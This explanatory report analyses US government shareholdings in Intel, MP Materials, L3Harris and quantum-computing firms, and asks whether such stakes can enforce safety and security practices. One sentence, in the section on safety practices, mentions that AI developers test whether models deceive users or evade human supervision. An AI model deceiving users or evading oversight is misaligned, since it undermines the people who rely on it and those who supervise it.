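# Government Equity Stakes in Chip and AI Companies as a Means of Oversight

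## What a government shareholding can and cannot control

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company through its shares, and governments have long held such stakes in private companies. The United States owned a minority share of each of its first two national banks. During the Great Depression, the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation owned stakes in about half of the country's banks (Grabenstein, 2025, *What you need to know about the government’s 10% stake in Intel*). From the 1950s on, Washington bought shares mainly in emergencies, most recently to rescue banks and carmakers in the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2025, the second Trump administration has instead taken stakes in companies that were in no imminent danger of failing, the largest of them in the chipmaker Intel. President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both want the public to own part of the leading AI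 companies as well (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*).

Whether a government can use its stake in a chip or AI company to make the company safer depends on the rights that come with the shares. Two governments with the same percentage may hold quite different rights, so the percentage alone doesn't show much about what either can do.

### Votes and vetoes

In an American company, the board of directors is in charge. Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive to run the business. Shareholders also vote on mergers, changes to the company's charter and a few other large matters, but not on how long to test a product or when to sell it. A shareholder may propose a resolution on such a question at the annual meeting, but most of these resolutions are only advisory, and the board may disregard them even if they pass.

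Shareholder votes affect safety indirectly, through the choice of directors. That can be enough for a determined holder with enough shares. Grabenstein notes that in the 1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation sometimes voted its bank shares to change the management or cut bankers' pay. The federal government's voting rights in its current holdings range from none, to a promise to vote with management, to a free vote, according to *How the Government Invests*, the Council on Foreign Relations' commentary on its tracker of federal deals. At Intel, the government signed a voting agreement, a contract that requires it to vote with the board on most matters.

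Even when a government can vote its shares freely, a stake of the usual size gives it little power. Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares, the government owns 10 million, and the board opposes a resolution that the government supports. If every share votes, the resolution needs more than 50 million votes, so the government must win over 40 million of the other 90 million, or 44%. At 80% turnout, it still needs about 30 million of the other 70 million, or 43%. Its own shares would be enough only if turnout fell below 20%. A 10% stake cannot block much either. Where a charter requires the consent of two thirds of all shares, defeating a proposal takes more than 33 million shares. In a company with many small owners, a 10% holder will get a hearing from management, and other investors may follow its lead, but it has to persuade them to win a contested vote.

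A shareholder with 51% of the votes can normally elect the whole board, even if every other shareholder objects. *The Commerce Department Asked for a 51 Percent Controlling Stake* (Bolt, 2026) reported in November that the department had formally asked for a 51% stake in a company called Pure Lithium. The stakes the department has announced in chip companies are all far smaller.

Instead of the 10 million shares, the government could hold a single golden share, which is a special share, or a clause in the charter, that lets its holder veto listed decisions whatever fraction of the company it owns. If the list includes moving the head office abroad, the government can block the move even if all 100 million ordinary shares vote for it. The veto does not depend on counting votes, so it works even if the share pays no dividend and has no resale value. The federal government has held such a right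 in US Steel since 2025. The *Government Ownership Dashboard*, a register of federal holdings from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a set of vetoes over certain business decisions with no conventional economic interest attached.

A golden share only lets a government veto decisions on a set list. A veto over plant closures, for example, would not let it stop the hasty release of an AI model. With a veto over model releases, the government could hold up a launch, but it could not directly order a test that the company had never planned to run. It could bargain by withholding consent until the company ran the test, which is probably the most a veto can do for safety.

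### Board seats, information, warrants and the power to sell

A board seat gives its holder more influence than a vote at the annual meeting. A director reads the board's papers, questions executives, and votes on budgets, the appointment of the chief executive and, if the board reserves that decision, product releases. But if a government nominates only one of eleven directors, the other ten can outvote that director. Under American law, the director also owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, regardless of who made the nomination, and may have to keep the board's confidential discussions from the government.

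Information rights are contractual rights to see company records that other shareholders cannot see. They do not change any decision by themselves, but a shareholder without them may not know that there is a decision to contest. A listed company's public filings cover its finances and main business risks, and seldom report the result of a particular safety test. Unlisted companies may file nothing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found no securities filings for several companies in which the government has taken stakes, including the laser developer xLight. Even at Intel, the government's stake is passive and comes without a board seat or information rights.

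A warrant is a right to buy new shares later at a fixed price, and it carries no votes until the holder uses it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Defense Department has a ten-year option on a further 3.75% of the mining company Trilogy Metals at one cent a share. Some warrants come into force only if a stated event occurs, and these can affect a decision before anyone exercises them. If selling a division would let the government buy cheap new shares, existing owners have a reason to keep the division, because the new shares would reduce their percentage of the company. A contract could also tie a warrant to a serious safety failure, but the known triggers are industrial. Part of the Trilogy warrant depends on the building of an access road, and the Intel warrant depends on the company giving up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

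The government's remaining power is to sell its shares. Threatening to sell has some force if investors value the government's presence, and there is evidence that they do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that federal involvement had lifted the share prices of many of the companies, and that Intel's had risen more than 300% in the year after the first news of talks about a stake. Federal involvement can hardly account for all of that rise. Managers who own shares would not want the effect reversed. But selling is a very crude way to change one safety practice. The price may fall while the government is still selling, the new owner may care less about safety, and the government loses its rights as a shareholder once it has sold.

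### The state's other dealings with the same company

A government that buys shares in a company keeps its other powers. *Government Ownership Stakes in Companies Becoming Routine Under Trump* (DeHaven, 2026) describes the government as now acting "as regulator, customer, financier, and shareholder". Each role carries different powers. A regulator applies a law to every company in an industry, including those in which the state owns nothing, and can fine or stop the ones that disobey. A customer can write requirements into a contract for the goods it buys. A funder can attach conditions to a grant or loan, pay in instalments and demand the money back. A shareholder has only the rights described above, in one company.

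Some of the influence credited to government shareholdings comes from other powers. In August 2025, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for permission to sell certain chips there. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the government made this deal without owning any of either company. The government's leverage was its control over exports. Trump also publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, and got him to the White House within days, before the government had bought any shares in Intel.

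Taking shares can even reduce a government's influence. Under the 2022 CHIPS Act, which funds US semiconductor manufacturing and research, the government had promised Intel grants that depended on the company's progress. The legal scholar James Tierney argues in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that when the administration turned those grants into stock, it gave up the means of holding Intel to its commitments and got no control in exchange. The case for equity concerns money more than control. Crebo-Rediker (2026) writes in *The Shareholder State* that a grant may give too much value to a company's existing owners and a loan may overburden the company, whereas shares let taxpayers gain from a success that public money helped to bring about. Both can be right, because a stake may be a good bargain for the Treasury but a poor means of oversight.

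A government's roles as shareholder and regulator can also conflict, since it stands to lose money when it strictly regulates a company it owns shares in. CSIS gives export controls as an example.

### What safety practices are

Safety practices are how a company tests for harm, decides on training and release, secures its technology and reports incidents. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or evades human supervision. Managers then decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. Some of the same questions arise earlier, because a company may use a model internally long before it sells access. Protecting a model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, matters because a thief who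 copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Incident reporting means telling the authorities, and sometimes the public, when a model has done harm or a safeguard has failed.

A chipmaker has to prevent anyone from tampering with its chips or stealing their designs during manufacturing, which is especially important to military buyers. It also has to comply with export rules by checking who its customers are and obtaining licences for restricted chips. It may try to control where chips go after the first sale, since a permitted buyer can resell them to a forbidden one. These controls matter for AI because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so controlling the chips gives some control over who can build one. But it doesn't affect how carefully a developer tests its model, and even owning an entire chip factory would give a government no information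 about that testing.

Managers and engineers make nearly all of these decisions, often within days or weeks. Few of them ever reach a shareholders' meeting.

### Five conditions for influence

For a shareholding to change a safety practice, five conditions have to hold together.

1. Information: a government that never learns of a failed test or a diverted shipment has no occasion to act.
2. A right that covers the decision: without one, the government can ask the company to change course but cannot require it.
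3. Expertise: officials who cannot judge a test result for themselves have to take the management's word for it.
4. A motive to put safety first: an owner that mainly wants a higher share price, more domestic production or a faster launch may use its rights to push the other way.
5. Freedom to use the right: a vote that a contract has already promised to the board gives the government nothing to bargain with.

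A regulator needs most of the same things. A statute can supply the first two for a whole industry by requiring every company to report and giving an agency power over the decision, while a shareholder has to negotiate for them with each company.

Expertise and motive are harder to write into a contract. Crebo-Rediker observes that Washington is building a varied portfolio before it has settled how to authorise, value, manage and report on its holdings. Those are financial tasks, which a government can presumably learn more easily than how to evaluate AI models. Axios calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, which gives the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. An owner with that much at stake also has some reason to fear a disaster, since it would lower the share price. But postponing a launch costs shareholders money immediately, whereas much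 of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, so profit alone will not make a government as careful an owner as the public would want.

### The American holdings in late 2026

No federal agency publishes a list of the government's stakes, so outsiders count them. According to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026), at the end of October 2026 the Cato Institute counted 40 and the Council on Foreign Relations 43. Only the Council counts purchases by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that Congress expressly authorised in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Neither figure is the number of companies whose shares the government now owns. Cato's dashboard includes pending deals, unused warrants and the US Steel golden share, and some of the 40 are based on letters of intent, which precede any final agreement.

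The number of deals is rising quickly. Smitson (2026) reported Cato's count of 34 on 2 October in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, and DeHaven (2026) revised it to 40 three weeks later in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. In July, Roytburg put the money involved at $26.7 billion across 30 deals, of which Intel accounted for $8.9 billion, or a third. The Commerce Department had made more than half of the deals.

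The latest four of the 40 stakes Cato counts date from 22 October, when the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent for up to $389 million in CHIPS Act research awards. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) gives the purpose as strengthening the supply chain for energy semiconductors. The department is to get a minority stake in each company, on terms Ehsan quotes as "non-controlling" and "non-voting", so it will not be able to use these shares to elect directors.

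Officials explain the stakes in financial and industrial terms. In a July release on awards to seven semiconductor companies, NIST (2026) states that the Commerce Department takes equity "to enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer", and it used the same words for its awards to quantum-computing companies. In *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, Nazzaro (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on domestic capabilities, well-paid jobs and American leadership in semiconductors. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, called the Intel purchase something like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. These explanations combine industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries or secure their supply, with the hope of a financial return. One account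 of federal shareholding does include influence over company decisions. In *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*, Henagan (2026) describes the Development Finance Corporation's power to buy equity as an effort to gain such influence, though Congress designed that power for projects in developing countries.

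## Intel: the largest shareholder that votes with the board

Intel makes processors for personal computers and servers. It was the world's largest chip manufacturer for more than two decades, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company had overtaken it by 2017. Intel lost $19 billion in 2024. Since 2021 it has been building up a foundry business, which makes chips designed by other companies and needs very expensive factories. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion in CHIPS Act grants for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The administration had already promised Intel about $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged most of this money, which Intel had not yet received, for shares in the company.

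### The pressure on Intel in August 2025

Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the new administration put the rest on hold to renegotiate it, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Much of what is known about the following months comes from a lawsuit that Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, filed against the company's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) draws on board papers that Intel had given him. It is one side's account, but it rests partly on public statements that anyone can check.

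On 5 August 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive in March. Cotton cited reports that Tan held stakes in hundreds of Chinese manufacturing and chip firms, eight of them with ties to the Chinese military. Tan had also run Cadence Design Systems, which had recently pleaded guilty to illegally selling its products to a Chinese military university. Cotton questioned whether Intel could meet the security rules attached to its grant. Two days later, Trump wrote on social media that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025) noted that Trump gave no evidence or details of the conflict.

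Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August. Calcalist reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were the only cabinet members there, and that Trump asked Tan how he planned to turn Intel around. Trump later said that he had told Tan the United States should get 10% of the company, and that Tan had replied that he would consider it.

About a week later David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, phoned Intel with the offer. Notes of his calls became public in November 2026, when WIRED reported on newly unredacted documents from Paisner's suit. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, quotes Shapiro warning Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro added that the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary prepared for the directors,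 Shapiro acknowledged that they could refuse but warned that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the directors found the economic terms unattractive "in their current form". They approved the deal two days later, on 22 August. Trump then boasted that he had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion.

In their motion to dismiss the suit, Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Intel received $5.695 billion on 27 August, the day the deal closed, which supports their argument. But the board could have won concessions and still been under heavy pressure. On either account, the government's leverage came from both the money it was withholding and the president's public attack on the chief executive.

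### What the government received

Under Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025), the Commerce Department released $8.8698 billion for 433.323 million new shares, an average of $20.47 each. Intel called this a purchase in its press release, while Trump said the shares were free. Which description is right depends on whether the grants already belonged to Intel, one of the questions in Paisner's suit.

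Commerce immediately received 274.583 million shares for $5.695 billion of the factory grants, or about $20.74 per share. Intel holds another 158.74 million shares in escrow for the department, corresponding to the $3.1748 billion due under Secure Enclave, and releases one share for every $20 it receives from the programme. Commerce can neither vote nor sell these shares until they are released.

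If the programme ends before Intel has received all the money, Commerce gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. If the last $1 billion were never paid, for example, 50 million shares would be left in escrow, and Commerce would get 25 million of them free. If it paid the $1 billion, it would get all 50 million, so the payment buys 25 million extra shares at $40 each. Whenever Intel's shares trade below $40, and they were well below that when the parties signed, the department would do better as an investor to withhold the money, even though the government as a customer wants the chips.

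The government's 433 million shares are about 9% of Intel's stock, though press reports usually put the stake at 10%. The shares were equal to 9.9% of those that existed in June 2025, but Intel issued new shares to the government, which enlarged the total. At closing, Commerce could vote only about 6% because the Secure Enclave shares were still in escrow.

Commerce also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. They expire in August 2030, and Commerce can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business. The warrants therefore penalize Intel for selling the factories, and the penalty has grown with the share price. At $25 a share, roughly the price implied by Trump's valuation, the government would have gained about $1.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense by using the warrants. At $57.40, Intel's closing price on 27 November 2026,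 it would gain about $9 billion.

Intel can still sell the foundry if a buyer offers enough to make up for the penalty. The warrants are the only part of the deal aimed at a particular business decision, and they depend on who owns the factories, regardless of how the factories are run or whom they supply.

### How Commerce must vote

Before the deal, Lutnick said that no arrangement would give the government voting or governance rights, according to Slashdot's *Trump Confirms US Is Seeking 10% Stake In Intel* (2025). The shares Commerce received do carry votes, but the department has agreed to cast them for every nominee and proposal the board recommends and against every one it does not. It must also count its shares as present at each meeting, which helps the company reach a quorum, and it may not support other shareholders' attempts to act by written consent unless the board recommends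 doing so.

Commerce may vote as it likes in three cases:

- The vote is about Intel doing something that would break the agreement or the warrants.
- The proposal would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the federal government.
- The proposal would seriously hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

Commerce also never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. These exceptions protect the government's investment and its dealings with Intel, and they could matter a good deal if the board proposed a merger with a foreign company that Washington distrusted. They are of little use for safety. Suppose shareholders propose that Intel publish a yearly report on how its chips reach forbidden buyers, and the board objects. More reporting would hardly damage Intel's relationship with the government, so Commerce would have to vote against the proposal,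 even though it administers US export controls and its officials might very much want to read the report.

The promise also makes it harder for other shareholders to defeat the board. If Commerce holds 9 of every 100 votes and everyone votes, a challenger needs more than 50 of the remaining 91, or 55%. At 70% turnout, the challenger needs more than 35 of the other 61, or 57%. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, its notice to investors about the deal, acknowledged that the voting duty would reduce other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors. It also warned that the government might become Intel's largest shareholder. Tierney calls this arrangement a "silent partner" model, in which the public provides the capital but has no say in how the company uses it.

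The restriction protects Intel from political interference. Two weeks before the signing, the president had publicly demanded the chief executive's removal, and without the restriction his administration could have pursued that demand at the next annual meeting. But it also prevents a well-informed official from using the shares to press for better security.

Commerce also has little chance of finding out what it might want to change, because it has no board seat or information rights. Intel must supply the reports that Commerce needs to resell its shares, but it can do this by filing them publicly.

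Commerce has been free to sell its shares since late August 2026, a year after the closing. It can sell only through offerings spread among many investors or through a government auction, so it cannot sell its whole stake to one owner who would press management harder. Intel's board can also postpone a registered offering for up to 45 days at a time, and up to 90 days in any year, if it judges that a sale would seriously harm the company.

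### The grant conditions that lapsed

The 2024 grant gave the government more say over Intel than its shares do. Under the *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), Intel received money as it reached construction milestones, and Commerce could withhold payment if Intel broke the terms. When the share deal closed, the two sides signed an amendment that removed most of those terms, including whole articles of the agreement (Intel's *Form 8-K*, 29 August 2025).

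| Subject | Under the 2024 grant | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel reached milestones | The remaining $5.695 billion at once |
| Profits | Commerce received part of the cash flow from certain projects above a threshold, up to 75% of what it had paid | No share of project profits |
| Reporting | Regular reports, and notice within five business days of changes such as a new director | No reporting duty under the grant |
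| Inspection | Officials could visit and audit the plants and read project records | No right under the grant |
| Export controls | Intel had to obey the rules and maintain procedures for doing so, or risk its funding | The law still applies, but a breach no longer breaks the grant |
| Workers | Federal wage rules and workforce commitments | Only what the law requires |
| Foreign expansion | Limits on new capacity, joint research and licensing in or with certain foreign countries and entities | The limits remain |
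| Use of the money | Approved costs only | The same |

The inspection right was fairly broad. Employees of the department, its inspector general and the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, could examine any project and the records related to it. Intel could withhold trade secrets unrelated to a project's performance, and competitively sensitive details such as its manufacturing recipes. These powers were mainly for checking that Intel was building what it had promised and spending the money properly, and were never a full system of safety oversight. But an official who suspected Intel of breaking export rules could invoke the contract and hold back money not yet paid.

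In the old grant, Intel had also stated that it maintained plans and procedures to protect sensitive information and prevent unauthorised access to its systems. The amendment exempted the final payment from that whole set of statements, so Intel did not have to confirm them again to get the money.

Commerce kept the right to reclaim money if Intel failed to complete its projects, but the amendment greatly weakened that right by redefining completion. A project now counts as complete once Intel's total spending on all the projects reaches the maximum award of $7.865 billion. Intel certified in August 2025 that it had already spent at least that much. Read literally, the new definition made the Ohio factory complete when the amendment took effect, though Tan had announced a month earlier that Intel was slowing its construction. Two of the surviving protections may have expired almost at once,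 because they last only until completion. One forbids Intel to become a "foreign entity of concern", and the other requires it to keep certain commitments it had made under the CHIPS Act.

Another deleted clause covered a sale of the foundry. To keep its grant after a change of control, Intel would have had to continue making advanced chips in the United States, try to finish the projects, and, together with the foundry, spend at least $5 billion a year on American semiconductor research. It would also have had to buy at least 60% of its most advanced manufacturing from the foundry. The warrants replaced these conditions with a financial penalty.

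### Security, exports and the use of chips

The administration described the stake as a matter of national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*, but the continuing duties in the share agreement are about issuing, listing, selling and voting shares. They don't cover how Intel protects its designs, how it screens its customers or what those customers do with its chips. Intel stated that it held the permits and had made the filings its business required, apart from any minor gaps. That statement described its position at the time of the deal and gives Commerce no power to supervise Intel's compliance afterwards.

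So the deal left Cotton's question about the security rules unanswered, and deleted contract terms on export compliance that bore directly on it.

Secure Enclave may be an exception. Intel's obligations under that programme are still in force, and a contract for military and intelligence chips very probably has strict security terms. Outsiders cannot check, because the terms are secret and Intel refused to show them to Paisner. Any such terms bind Intel because the government is paying for the chips. They predate the stake and would not depend on it.

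Congress could strengthen the government's position, because Commerce may amend the share agreement without Intel's consent when a change in federal statute requires it. If Congress passed a law giving the government access to security records at every company in which it owns shares, Commerce could presumably add that right to the Intel agreement. It can't currently add such a term on its own.

### The lawsuit over the stake

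Paisner sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Commerce moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on 10 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. On 21 May, Intel and the government each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The hearing is set for 10 December 2026. On a motion to dismiss, a court normally asks whether the allegations, if true, would justify a remedy, so the hearing is unlikely to settle what happened in August 2025.

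Paisner argues that the deal is void because only Congress can authorise a federal agency to become part-owner of a listed company, and it has not done so. He says the CHIPS Act offers grants and loan guarantees but does not mention shares. According to TechSpot, the Justice Department replies that the act expressly allows the deal.

The government might defend that reading by pointing to the wording of the grant. Intel and Commerce signed it under provisions of the CHIPS Act as an "other transaction", a flexible kind of federal agreement, on terms that the secretary considers appropriate. If those terms can include shares, the department has considerable freedom. But Congress expressly gave the Development Finance Corporation the power to buy stakes, which suggests that it grants such a power explicitly when it intends to. On the arguments made public so far, Paisner seems to have the stronger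 case on this point, though a judge may never reach it. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial base policy at the Defense Department until 2025, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She argues that Intel's shareholders are resisting an elastic reading of federal law, which Congress seems unable to do.

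The answer also matters for oversight because, if the secretary may demand shares when he considers them appropriate, he could for the same reason demand security audits or tighter export checks as a condition of a grant. The 2024 agreement already contained terms of that kind, and the government didn't need shares to enforce them.

Paisner also claims that the government extorted the shares. He argues that Intel gave up stock worth about $11 billion for money it had already earned or had a right to receive, and that the directors agreed because they feared Trump would attack them as he had attacked Tan. He adds that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes backed by the government, including work for the Commerce Department.

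The claim that Intel got nothing of value is probably too strong. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory grants and had asked for another $850 million it had earned. The rest still depended on milestones, at least on paper, and the deal brought Intel that money immediately and with far fewer conditions. Intel can point to this relief as a real benefit, but the more valuable it was, the more control the government gave up when it took the shares.

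Paisner's remaining complaint is that the directors kept the government's voting power for themselves, and so gained a personal benefit that no other shareholder received. They could have issued non-voting shares or neutralised the votes in some other way. Non-voting shares would have kept the administration out of board elections just as well, without giving the directors a supporter at every meeting. This would have made little difference to the government, because it has no choice in how to cast most of its votes.

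He asks the court to cancel the shares and warrants and to award damages, but he does not ask Intel to return the money. If he wins, the court may have to decide whether Intel's old grant obligations apply again, since the deal that ended them would be void.

### The stake's value and the government's influence since

The stake has been a very good investment so far. TechSpot put its value at close to $25 billion in late November 2026, nearly three times the $8.87 billion in grants the government exchanged for it. That was after Intel's stock fell in late October, on its worst day since 1974. The figure includes all the escrowed shares, some of which Intel may not have released yet.

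The government could lose money as an Intel shareholder from its own export controls, because customers outside the United States accounted for 76% of the company's revenue in 2024. If a new export rule lowered Intel's share price by 5%, the government's holding would lose about $1.2 billion. This risk does not show that Commerce has weakened any rule to protect its shares.

There is much less evidence that the government has influenced Intel as a shareholder. Before Intel agreed, Shapiro urged the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Stan reports the remark from the court documents, which end with the signing and do not show whether officials later found Intel any business. If officials did, the help would have come from the government's power over those customers.

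It is also hard to tell whether the warrants have influenced Intel's plans for its foundry. In July 2025, before the government asked for any shares, Intel's chief executive, Tan, said the company was deeply committed to foundry investment in the United States. If Intel keeps its factories until the warrants expire in 2030, it may be doing what he already intended.

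## US stakes in defence, quantum and minerals companies

Six weeks before the Intel deal, the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials and gained the power to forbid certain decisions, which the Commerce Department did not get at Intel. MP runs the only rare earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California. Two rare earth metals, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strong magnets used in missiles, aircraft and electric motors. China does more than 90% of the world's rare earth refining, according to CSIS, and the department wanted a supplier that Chinese competitors could not drive out of business.

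### MP Materials and the guaranteed price

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to pay $400 million for preferred stock in the rare earth producer MP Materials. It can convert this stock into ordinary shares, and it may invest up to $350 million more. It also received a ten-year warrant to buy ordinary shares at about $30 each. Most reports put the stake at 15%. Mason, Sainz and colleagues, in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, a law firm's guide to the terms, explain that this figure combines the shares from the conversion and the warrant, and divides them by the number of shares that existed before the deal. The new shares would increase the total, so the department would own 15 of every 115, or about 13%. It would still be the largest shareholder, as Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) noted.

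The shares probably matter less to MP than the department's other promises. The department guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for ten years on its neodymium-praseodymium products, whether MP sells them, stores them or turns them into magnets. At the time, this was over $40 more than the Chinese benchmark price. If the market price is $70, the department pays MP the $40 difference. If the price rises to $130, MP gives the department 30% of the extra $20, or $6 a kilogram.

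The department also undertook to ensure that every magnet made at a planned new factory has a military or commercial buyer for ten years. MP expects to start commissioning the factory in 2028 and aims to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026), a digest of the company's presentation, adds that the department guarantees the project $140 million a year in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, rising by 2% annually. MP also received a $150 million federal loan at one percentage point above the government's ten-year borrowing cost. Two private financial institutions committed $1 billion to the factory, and within days Apple signed a $500 million supply agreement, with $200 million paid in advance.

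The MP Materials deal is one of the strongest cases for public support in the portfolio. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) argue in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* that the package lets MP meet American defence needs for the foreseeable future and compete abroad. Without it, a Chinese producer could cut prices until MP's new factory failed. But the protection against this comes from the guaranteed price, which the Pentagon could have offered without buying shares. The stake gives taxpayers a way to recover some of the value that their guarantee creates.

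In return, MP accepted limits on its governance and its customers. It needs the department's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board or to make certain share and asset deals, and it must oppose any shareholder's nominee who is not a US citizen. It also had to end its share buyback programme and stop selling to certain foreign trading partners. These terms resemble a golden share, though they come from a contract, and they give the Pentagon control over who owns MP, who directs it and who gets its products. None of the restrictions that Mason and colleagues list concerns how MP handles chemicals and waste or protects its miners.

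The department relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president finance production for national defence. Purchases under it are exempt from the usual competitive bidding requirement. The exemption made an unusual deal possible, but the department did not have to let a rival offer better terms, which creates the sort of opportunity for favouritism that CSIS warns about. MP told investors that the "unconventional use" of the law, and the need for further government funding, left the deal open to challenge.

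The Commerce Department has since made its own minerals deals with CHIPS Act money. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Semiconductors* (2026) found that Commerce has started considering how much equity a company offers when it sets the size of an award. USA Rare Earth gave the department shares worth $277 million for a $277 million award, and warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. On those figures, the public got full value for the award, which it would not have got from an ordinary grant.

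### L3Harris and the rocket motors

L3Harris Technologies, a large defence contractor, makes the solid rocket motors for several American missiles, including the Tomahawk and the PAC-3 interceptor. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the business that makes them, Missile Solutions, and L3Harris (2026) announced in April that the deal had closed. The Pentagon holds warrants and a preferred security that will convert into ordinary shares when Missile Solutions goes public. L3Harris will keep more than 80% of Missile Solutions.

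Chris Kubasik, who runs L3Harris, told investors that the government would have no board seats and no influence on management. "It's just an economic investment," he said, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to invest $1B in L3Harris rocket-motor spinoff* (2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wants more rocket motors sooner. Its officials argue that investing directly in critical suppliers saves time and money and lets them address weak points in the supply chain before these delay missile production. They also expect the public to profit from the spinoff's listing.

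That profit will have to wait, because in July L3Harris postponed the company's listing from the second half of 2026 to mid-2027. It thought investors were undervaluing the business. According to Washington Technology's *L3Harris presses pause on Missile Solutions IPO plan* (2026), Kubasik said the business was negotiating $20 billion of new contracts, which would triple its order backlog. Much of that work presumably depends on the Pentagon, either directly or through the missile makers it buys from, so the Pentagon's purchases over the next year may affect what its own shares are worth on the first day of trading.

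Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha, asked why the money went to L3Harris when Northrop Grumman, Anduril and Ursa Major also make missiles or rockets. He also asked how the Pentagon could earn a return without a conflict of interest. Kubasik responded to such doubts by saying that competition would be fair and at arm's length. He told Semafor (*Pentagon’s $1B stake to shake up defense industry, CEO says*, 2026) that the spin-off was a first step towards more competition in the industry.

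Kubasik's argument about competition is weak. The new company would be listed separately, but L3Harris would still control it, so the Pentagon would not gain an independent supplier. L3Harris's motor business and Northrop's have long dominated the market, and start-ups trying to enter it will have to bid against a company that their main customer partly owns.

The government's direct financial incentive to favour Missile Solutions is fairly small, however. Suppose the Pentagon orders $1 billion of motors and the company makes a 10% profit on them. L3Harris owns over 80% of the company, so the government's share of that $100 million is less than $20 million. A rival that bid 2% less would save the Pentagon $20 million. Officials who have presented the investment as a new model for defence purchasing may have a stronger motive, since the model would look like a mistake if the company lost a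 big contract.

### Quantum computers and chip research

Commerce has spread its money much more widely. In May 2026 it signed letters of intent with nine quantum-computing companies for $2.013 billion (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*, 2026). Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to tackle some problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Nobody yet knows which design will work best, so Commerce chose companies using several different ones. Six are to get up to $100 million each, and a seventh, Diraq, up to $38 million, to work on problems such as high error rates and unreliable components.

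The other two awards pay for factories. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, is to receive $375 million for a plant that can serve many designs. IBM is to receive $1 billion for a new subsidiary that will make superconducting quantum wafers. The subsidiary is Anderon, in Albany, New York, according to Optics & Photonics News. The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn* reports that IBM will add $1 billion of its own. According to the announcement, Commerce will receive a minority stake in "each company", but it is unclear whether that means IBM or Anderon. The $1 billion would buy only a very small share of IBM but could buy a large share of a new subsidiary.

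These deals would make the government a shareholder in most publicly traded quantum companies. An investor in nearly all the competitors has little reason to favour one over another. It has more reason to favour the group over a newcomer or a foreign company, neither of which can object as a shareholder.

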